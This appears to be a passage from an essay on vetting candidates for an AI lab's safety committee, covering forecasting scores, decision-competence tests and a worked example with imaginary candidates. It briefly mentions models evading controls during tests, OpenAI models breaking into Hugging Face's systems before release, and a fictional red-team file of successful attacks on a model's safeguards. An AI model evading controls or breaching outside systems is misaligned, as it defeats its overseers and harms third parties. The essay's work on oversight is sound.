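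It will be almost impossible to judge these forecasts by results. If a year passes without a catastrophe, someone who said 4% and someone who said 1% will both have nearly perfect scores, and the evidence will favour the second person by only 99 to 96. If the catastrophe happens, scoring forecasts will not be a priority. A panel that wants to test Christiano's view has to ask him for probabilities of nearer events that he would expect if he is right, such as more models evading controls during tests.

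He also cannot decide how to vote from the 4% alone, because it covers the whole industry over a year, while the committee decides about one company's model on one date. He would need to estimate how much that release would add to the risk and how much a delay would reduce it.

### How many forecasts a panel would need

Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is truly 0.04 better than another's, which is about the improvement that probability training produced among people working alone in the first year of the Good Judgment Project. Luck can easily hide this gap on any single question. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference after n questions is 0.2/√n. It therefore takes 100 questions for the true gap to equal two standard errors, the usual test for ruling out chance.

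Even then, the observed gap would pass the test only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below 0.04 as above it. The panel would need about 200 questions to raise that chance to 80%.

A panel has to choose someone and may be content with a good guess. If the differences follow a bell curve, this is how often the better forecaster would have the better average:

| Independent questions | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead |
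|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

The olympiad bet is in the first row. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, also asks for a long record. It says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that people must answer at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider certifying them as superforecasters.

The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. Someone who underestimates the overall pace of progress will get questions about mathematics, programming and revenue wrong together. If the score differences on 100 questions all have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they provide only about as much information as nine independent questions (100/10.9). Adding more questions with the same correlation would never raise this above ten. The superforecasters' poor record on AI may therefore reflect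 one large mistake that affected many of their answers, and a forecaster who got every question right may have made only one correct judgment.

### AI systems as forecasters

The same problem of noise makes it hard to tell whether people still forecast better than AI. People usually won clearly in 2024 and 2025. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points a question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found this gap far too small, compared with the variation between questions, to show that the people were better.

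The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems have also matched superforecasters on it. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the test leaves out discussion and revision, which are essential to how superforecasters work. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it matters little to a safety committee, whose members would otherwise rely on unaided guesses.

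An overseer can now get a respectable probability for many questions in minutes, so being able to produce one distinguishes a candidate less than it used to. A forecasting test, like a work sample, is therefore best held in person. A committee would also be unwise to rely on a lab's own model to forecast how dangerous that model is.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. A conditional forecast estimates how likely something is if something else happens first. Overseers need these forecasts most, such as the chance of a serious incident if the company releases the model now and the chance if it waits a month. People's conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the committee will choose only one option and nobody will see what the other would have led to.

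### Whether accurate forecasters decide well

Two overseers who make the same forecasts will have the same forecasting scores, but they may vote differently because they value the outcomes differently. In the earlier example, a $20 million delay was worthwhile if the chance of a $500 million incident was above 4%. If both overseers put the chance at 3%, but one also counts harm to the public and puts the cost of the incident at $1 billion, that person's threshold falls to 2% and they will vote to delay.

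Brier scores are also insensitive to some of the errors that matter most in an overseer. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 10% and an overseer thinks it is 2%. This error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0064, the square of 0.08, but it leads the overseer to approve when a delay was justified, with an expected loss of $50 million. A panel would need about 225 independent cases like this to distinguish that overseer from an accurate one by two standard errors. An excellent election forecaster could therefore be dangerously wrong about small risks without it showing in their record.

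Tournaments also give forecasters their questions, while overseers have to think of their own. Helen Toner thought to check whether GPT-4's safety approvals were missing without anyone asking her to estimate the chance. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman seem never to have asked how likely it was that most of the staff would threaten to leave. A good forecaster would probably have answered that question reasonably well, but only if someone had raised it.

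A forecasting record is useful evidence about one part of judgment. It deserves some weight when two candidates are otherwise similar, and more if the forecasts come with written reasons, because a panel can see which questions the candidate thought worth asking.

### Tests of decision-making competence

Psychologists have also tried to test decision-making directly. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave seven tasks to adults from varied backgrounds. One tests whether people change their choice when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains, and another whether they persist with a failing plan because they have already spent money on it. A third is a short test of calibration, in which people answer factual questions and rate how sure they are of each answer. Others test whether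 people can apply a stated rule for choosing between products and give consistent estimates of related risks.

People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so the researchers combined the results into a single score. People with higher scores reported fewer of the bad events that poor decisions can cause, such as bankruptcy. The link remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and demographic differences, which suggests that the tasks measure something that intelligence tests don't.

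The skill also seems to last. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) compared people's scores on a version of the test at age 19 with their scores on the adult version at 30. The scores were correlated even after allowing for cognitive ability, and higher scorers had lower rates of delinquency and cannabis use.

These findings are encouraging, but avoiding bankruptcy is very different from making decisions about a frontier model. People reported the bad events themselves, and some of those events were bad luck. Someone with a supportive family may both score well and stay out of trouble. Board candidates would probably make few of the mistakes that distinguish ordinary adults, so the test would be less able to tell them apart. The test also has known right answers and gives people all the information they need, whereas an overseer often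 has to notice that some information is missing. Many candidates will also have read about sunk costs and framing in popular books.

Still, experienced people can make these errors. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment in which the wording of a risky choice swayed US intelligence analysts more than it swayed college students. A safety committee can guard against this without testing anyone, by hearing the same risk described in two ways before it votes. For example, a 98% chance that a release causes no serious incident sounds reassuring, but if the committee approved 50 such releases, it should expect one serious incident.

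## A vetting procedure worked through for a safety committee seat

Interviews, career records and forecasts each reveal part of a candidate's judgment, so a selection panel needs a way to combine them. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol for big business decisions such as acquisitions. Under the protocol, which they describe in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), decision-makers choose a handful of criteria in advance, rate each one separately on the facts, and discuss the overall choice only after completing all the ratings. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman told an interviewer that an essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition".

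The idea came from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty, instead of giving a general impression. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the impressions had, and combining it with an intuitive rating made after the scoring predicted performance best. The evidence for using the protocol outside hiring is much weaker. Members of one venture capital firm said it had improved several of their investments, but Kahneman and his co-authors concede that measurable effects "will take years to assess".

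The example below applies the protocol to an imaginary lab, with imaginary candidates and scores. The lab's safety committee can stop a release and has five seats, one of them vacant. Two of the four sitting members are AI safety researchers, and none has led an organisation through a crisis. The candidates are an eminent executive who ran a medical device company and a technical specialist who has spent ten years testing AI models.

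Nobody has tested any of these steps on AI overseers, so the support for them comes from elsewhere.

| Step | Best available support |
|---|---|
| Scoring separate criteria before making an overall judgment | Direct evidence from hiring |
| Structured interview | Direct evidence from many other jobs |
| Simulated release decision | Direct evidence that work samples predict performance in other jobs |
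| Short-term forecasts | Direct evidence from politics and economics, weaker for AI |
| Assessors scoring alone | Statistical reasoning, and studies of how much professionals disagree |
| Disclosing conflicts | Analogy with auditors and bank directors |
| References from opponents | Analogy with the vetting of judges |
| Matching the candidate to the committee | Argument, with little data |
| Written reasons and later review | Proposals without a track record |

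### The decisions and the criteria

The panel starts with what the new member will have to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of 12 AI developers had a board-level risk committee providing oversight. At OpenAI, one of the three, the committee can review managers' decisions and demand reports from them, so a member has to know when to ask for a report as well as how to vote. The job may also grow. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an independent board with the final say on internal deployment, a company's own use of a model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems before any release, so these decisions can matter as much as launch decisions.

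Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, writes in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that good board members will get the chief executive replaced if that would serve the mission, and not otherwise. He would reject candidates nobody can picture "making waves", as well as those who feel useless when there are none to make. This test comes from his experience of boards rather than a study, but it adapts well to a safety committee, whose members should stop a release when the evidence justifies it and otherwise let it go ahead.

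The panel in the illustration settles on five criteria.

| Criterion | What a strong candidate does |
|---|---|
| Technical evidence | Works out what a safety test does and does not establish |
| Inquiry | Notices missing information and gets hold of it |
| Weighing risk | Compares the danger of a release with the cost of delay, and decides in time |
| Challenge | Opposes powerful colleagues when the facts justify it |
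| Planning | Foresees how staff, investors and officials will react, and prepares for it |

The procedure does not score candidates on eminence. Karnofsky complains that nonprofits often choose famous people who have little time for the work and don't want conflict. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, see more value in seniority, because managers may take senior people more seriously and tell them more. If so, the candidate's scores for inquiry and challenge will already reflect that benefit, and a separate score for eminence would count it twice.

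Karnofsky also warns against choosing directors for narrow expertise, which an organisation can get by hiring advisers. He makes an exception when the board needs an independent view of a technical subject to evaluate the chief executive. A safety committee fits this exception, because managers supply most of the test results it reviews.

### Conflicts, time and a small pool

Some failings should disqualify a candidate regardless of their other scores. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend assessing such make-or-break criteria first, and the panel chooses conflicts of interest and available time.

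Even a simple ban on owning shares in the lab gets complicated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of labs, points out that people can own a stake in an AI company indirectly through an index fund, and that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. In the illustration, the executive's index funds hold shares in the lab's largest investor, which the panel can accept if the holding is below a published limit. She would also have to leave the board of a company that sells computing power to the lab. The specialist, a former employee of the lab, owns shares in it that he cannot sell. A promise to sell them later would not be enough, because he would be voting on releases that affect their price. He agrees to give them to a charity before he joins.

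Both candidates must also free up one day a week and be available in an emergency. Schuett and colleagues note that the relevant expertise is scarce, and conditions like these shrink the pool further. Suppose 40 people have the necessary knowledge. If half have conflicts they can't remove, half of the rest lack the time, and half of those still left decline, only five remain.

The lab can enlarge the pool of candidates by paying properly, giving people time to dispose of shares, and teaching technical terms to good candidates from other fields. Karnofsky suggests asking whether someone is among the ten best people in the world for the seat, instead of whether they are acceptable. A panel with only five candidates left can't insist on that standard, but it should be free to appoint nobody and search again, as long as the four sitting members can still block a release.

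### References from opponents

Candidates for judgeships in England and Wales nominate two assessors, who fill in a set template, according to the Judicial Appointments Commission's *The judicial appointments system*. The template makes the answers easier to compare, but candidates naturally nominate people who think well of them.

The American Bar Association, a lawyers' organisation, consults more widely when it evaluates nominees for the US federal courts. Its volunteers hold at least 40 confidential interviews with judges, lawyers and others who know the nominee. They usually interview nominees near the end, so they can answer any criticism. The association's president, Bay (2025), described the process in a letter to the US attorney general, whose department had just cut off the association's access to nominees. The department accused the association of favouring Democratic presidents'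 choices, which Bay denied.

The association has rated at least 96.9% of nominees qualified in each administration of the past two decades. This could mean that presidents choose capable lawyers or that the standard is low. The share was even higher under presidents who let the association vet people before nominating them, because they could quietly drop anyone with a poor rating. A lab should therefore collect references before it announces a name, while it can still drop a candidate without embarrassing anyone.

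The panel vetting a candidate for a safety committee should interview some people who opposed the candidate on an important decision, though it doesn't need 40 interviews. The candidate can suggest one opponent, and the panel should find others through former colleagues or court records. It should ask each opponent what the candidate knew at the time, what the opponent argued, and whether the candidate's view changed. Opponents may hold grudges, so the panel should look for a document or a second witness before relying on a damaging story.

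In the illustration, the executive's former head of quality had wanted to recall a faulty device immediately. He says she refused until she had read the complaint files herself, which took a weekend, and then ordered the recall. A former director says she rarely opposed the company's founder. The specialist's former manager recalls that the specialist held up a launch for three weeks over a flaw that engineers then fixed in a day. The specialist was right about the flaw, though the whole leadership team disagreed with him, but he never asked how long the repair would take.

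### The interview and the problem of eminent candidates

Each candidate answers the two questions described earlier, one about a past decision to stop something and one about a hypothetical release, and the assessors score both candidates on the same scale. Karnofsky's essay suggests other useful questions, such as what should make a board consider replacing the chief executive and when it should defer to them. He has asked prospective board members such questions and says they mostly answer, "Huh, I don't really know."

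Eminent people may refuse to be tested, though lawyers who want to become High Court judges in England and Wales accept it. According to the Judicial Appointments Commission's *Guidance for selection days*, they discuss scenarios they might meet as judges and then give examples of their past work. The panel grades them from A to D on each skill before giving an overall grade. The visit takes about three hours.

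The comparison is imperfect because those lawyers applied for the job, whereas a lab often has to approach the people it wants. Counsel's *Competencies, consistency and scrutiny* reports that the commission simplified its High Court application process in 2018 to encourage strong candidates, which suggests that the burden of applying was a concern even there. *Josh Jacobson's quick takes* calls a full hiring round for board members "quite misdirected" and argues that the best candidates tend to hesitate because they are in demand and take the responsibility seriously.

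He is probably right about the hesitation, so a panel shouldn't hold it against anyone. The lab can approach people privately, pay them for the day and let them question the committee in return. But it shouldn't drop the exercise for a famous candidate, because someone who won't spend three hours on a practice file may also be unwilling to give up a weekend for a real one.

### A simulated release decision

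Counsel's *Passing the test* describes a competition for part-time criminal judges in which candidates had to rule on trial issues under a fictional body of law. Made-up rules reduce the advantage of people who already know the real ones. A lab can do the same with a fictional model and safety framework, which also stops candidates from repeating what they have read about a real case.

The candidate gets an hour with a file and 40 minutes with the panel, which is close to what judicial candidates get. In the file, the company's testers tried 200 attacks on the model's safeguards and none succeeded. An outside tester tried 40, and three succeeded. The summary for the committee lists no open issues, but an appendix lists one. The file omits the fact that nobody has tested the model with internet access. The candidate may ask for three more documents. An actor playing the chief executive says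 that a competitor will launch on Friday. Halfway through, the panel hands over an email in which an engineer says that a manager left the open issue out of the summary.

The two teams were almost certainly not testing the same thing, so their results shouldn't be combined into a single success rate of 1.25% (three successes in 240 attempts). If the outside tester's rate of 7.5% applied to both sets of attacks, the company would have had only about a one in six million chance of seeing 200 failures in a row (0.925^200). A good candidate would ask whether the teams used different attacks or different versions of the model.

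As in the interview, the assessors score the reasons rather than the vote. The executive misses the statistical point and averages the results. But she asks who wrote the summary, insists on speaking to the engineer without the chief executive, and postpones the launch for two days, listing what would settle the matter and drafting a message to staff. The specialist sees at once that the two tests don't match and that nobody has tried the model with internet access. But he uses all three requests on test data, overlooks the appendix until the email arrives, and decides only in the last minute.

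Candidates can rehearse for simulations. The Judicial Appointments Commission tells applicants that they can predict the kinds of questions they will face and recommends practising answers aloud. Eastern Eye's *Judge* reported that a senior judge claimed at a tribunal that some judges were passing live questions to consultants who coach candidates. The hearing also revealed that the commission reused questions from a bank.

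A lab fills a seat so rarely that it can write a new case each time, and the late email tests how candidates react to something they couldn't have prepared for. Some rehearsal is welcome, because a candidate who learns to read safety reports for the exercise can use that skill on the committee.

### Short-term forecasts

The panel asks how likely each of 20 events is to happen within two months, with brief reasons. For example, will outside researchers publish a way around a new model's safeguards? The superforecasters were accurate two years in a row, which is evidence against what Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call the Random Expert Hypothesis, that differences between experts are due to chance and do not last. If the hypothesis were true, it would make sense to ignore such forecasts altogether. However, the superforecasters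 answered many more than 20 questions.

Twenty answers are too few to rank two candidates on accuracy, so the panel leaves out the accuracy scores and uses the candidates' reasons as evidence of how they weigh risk. It also adds a question about how likely it is that a tenth of the staff would sign a letter of protest if the committee delayed a major release by a month. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman seem never to have asked a question of this kind.

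### Scoring alone

The panel has three assessors, two from outside the lab and none of them a manager. They rate both candidates on one criterion before moving to the next, so that a strong answer about statistics doesn't raise a candidate's marks on the other criteria. They submit their scores before discussing the candidates.

Suppose each assessor's score is typically off by one point. If the three assessors' errors are independent, their average score is typically off by 0.58 points (1/√3). If they talk first and the most senior person sways the others, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.82 points. Such errors can be large even among experts. Kahneman and his co-authors report that professionals whom a company treats as interchangeable often differ by 50% or more when they assess the same case.

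The assessors can agree on what a score means by copying the venture capital firm, which compares founders with a list of those it has already met. An assessor would ask whether the candidate handles conflict as well as the best director they have worked with, or more like an average one.

These are the average scores, from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Executive | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence | 2 | 5 |
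| Inquiry | 4 | 3 |
| Weighing risk | 4 | 3 |
| Challenge | 3 | 4 |
| Planning | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The assessors disagreed on the executive's score for challenge, giving her 2, 3 and 4, which average to 3. The assessor who gave her 2 believed the former director, and the one who gave her 4 was impressed by how she had handled the actor. The panel calls the former director again and asks for a specific occasion when she should have opposed the founder and didn't. He can name only one, a minor dispute over an office move, and the assessors keep their average at 3.

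### How the weights change the ranking

Kahneman and his co-authors advise against giving the criteria explicit weights because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition. That objection concerns whether people will accept a formula, not how well it predicts. The average of the army scores beat intuition, and formulas have matched or beaten experts in most of the comparisons Kahneman and Gary Klein cite. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the simple average, show it to the panel, and require a written reason for departing from it.

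Trying several weights is still useful as a check on how firm the ranking is.

| Weighting | Executive | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria equal | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Technical evidence counts double | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Planning counts double | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The specialist moves ahead if technical evidence gets over a third more weight than each of the other criteria, and nobody can say with confidence that it should get less than that. The 0.2 gap between the simple averages is also too small to mean much. If three assessors score both candidates on five criteria, with independent errors of typically one point, the difference between the candidates' averages will typically be off by about 0.37.

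The scores are still useful because they show where the candidates differ. The choice now depends on which of their strengths the committee lacks.

### What the committee already has

Some skills help a committee even if only one member has them. If one person can explain what a test failed to cover, the others can use the explanation. So for technical evidence, inquiry and planning, it is reasonable to ask how much a candidate would raise the committee's best score. The table compares the committee in the illustration with one of four former executives. In both, the best sitting member already scores 4 for inquiry, so neither candidate would raise that score.

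| Sitting members | Best technical score | Best planning score | Executive adds | Specialist adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI safety researchers and two others | 5 | 3 | 2 points for planning | Nothing |
| Four former executives | 2 | 5 | Nothing | 3 points for technical evidence |

For weighing risk and for challenge, however, the committee's average score matters more than its best score, because every member has a vote. The candidates are even across these two criteria, since the executive is a point ahead on one and the specialist on the other. The executive is therefore the better choice for the committee in the illustration, and the specialist would be better for the other committee.

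The calculation undervalues the specialist, because a third expert could catch the other two experts' mistakes and would still be there if one of them resigned. It also assumes that members listen to whoever knows most, but the Co-operative Bank's two experienced deputy chairs couldn't stop a purchase that the rest of the board wanted. A lab should therefore not appoint someone with a serious weakness merely because a colleague is strong in that area. If the committee had no technical expert, a minimum technical score of 3 would be sensible and would rule out the executive.

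*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside body of five to seven people to judge how well labs explain who can stop a dangerous decision. To ensure variety, it would reserve seats for people from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. Quotas like this prevent a committee of near-identical people, but a person's field is only a rough guide to their skills. A lawyer, for example, may be excellent at finding missing documents or may never have had to look for one.

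### The decision and the reasons

The people making the appointment may prefer someone who agrees with them. Karnofsky argues that a chief executive who controls who sits on the board undermines the board's main job, supervising the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found a similar problem below board level at OpenAI. The company's leaders, after consulting the board, appointed the internal group that advised on dangerous models, and the board relied on that group for information. Caputo wanted these appointments to require the board's approval.

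In this example, managers may send the panel written facts about a candidate, but they have no vote. The sitting committee members make the final choice. They too may want an undemanding colleague, so one assessor has to argue against the leading candidate. The Catholic Church long employed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that it canonised people faster than ever after abolishing the post in 1983, though the later saints may have been just as deserving.

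The committee appoints the executive. Before announcing the appointment, the members write down the scores, the strongest argument against her, how each of them voted, and the condition that the two researchers will brief her on every major safety test. The researchers sign this condition so that, unlike the bank's deputy chairs, they know about it. The specialist goes on a reserve list in case one of them leaves.

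Most of this record should stay confidential, or referees will stop being frank. But the lab can publish the criteria, the steps it followed and any conditions on the appointment. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed Paul Christiano's recusals and his role as a non-voting observer on the company's board, so a lab can publish such conditions without embarrassing the appointee.

### Review after a fixed term

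Karnofsky thinks that board members should regularly assess each other, but he has rarely seen it done and knows of no version with a good track record. A review therefore has to start from proposals. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions, would judge decisions by how they were made instead of how they turned out. They would ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not punish critics. They also think that counting the decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than counting the releases stopped.

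These questions suit a safety committee because people can answer them without knowing what a withheld model would have done, though they need records from the time of each decision. Since colleagues tend to judge each other generously, someone from outside the committee should read a sample of the records and interview a few of the lab's engineers.

The review must not become a way to punish dissent. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed three-year terms. Caputo points to the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms so that no single president can quickly replace them. On a five-seat committee with staggered terms, whoever controls appointments could replace a majority in two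 years if terms last three years, but would need three years if terms last five.

The committee gives the executive a three-year term, with one possible renewal, because the panel was unsure about her willingness to challenge people. After a year, she and the chair discuss whether the researchers' briefings are working. At the end of the term, the outside reviewer looks for times when the documents contradicted what the chief executive told the committee. If she repeatedly accepted such explanations without asking for the documents, the former director was right about her, and the committee should not renew her term.
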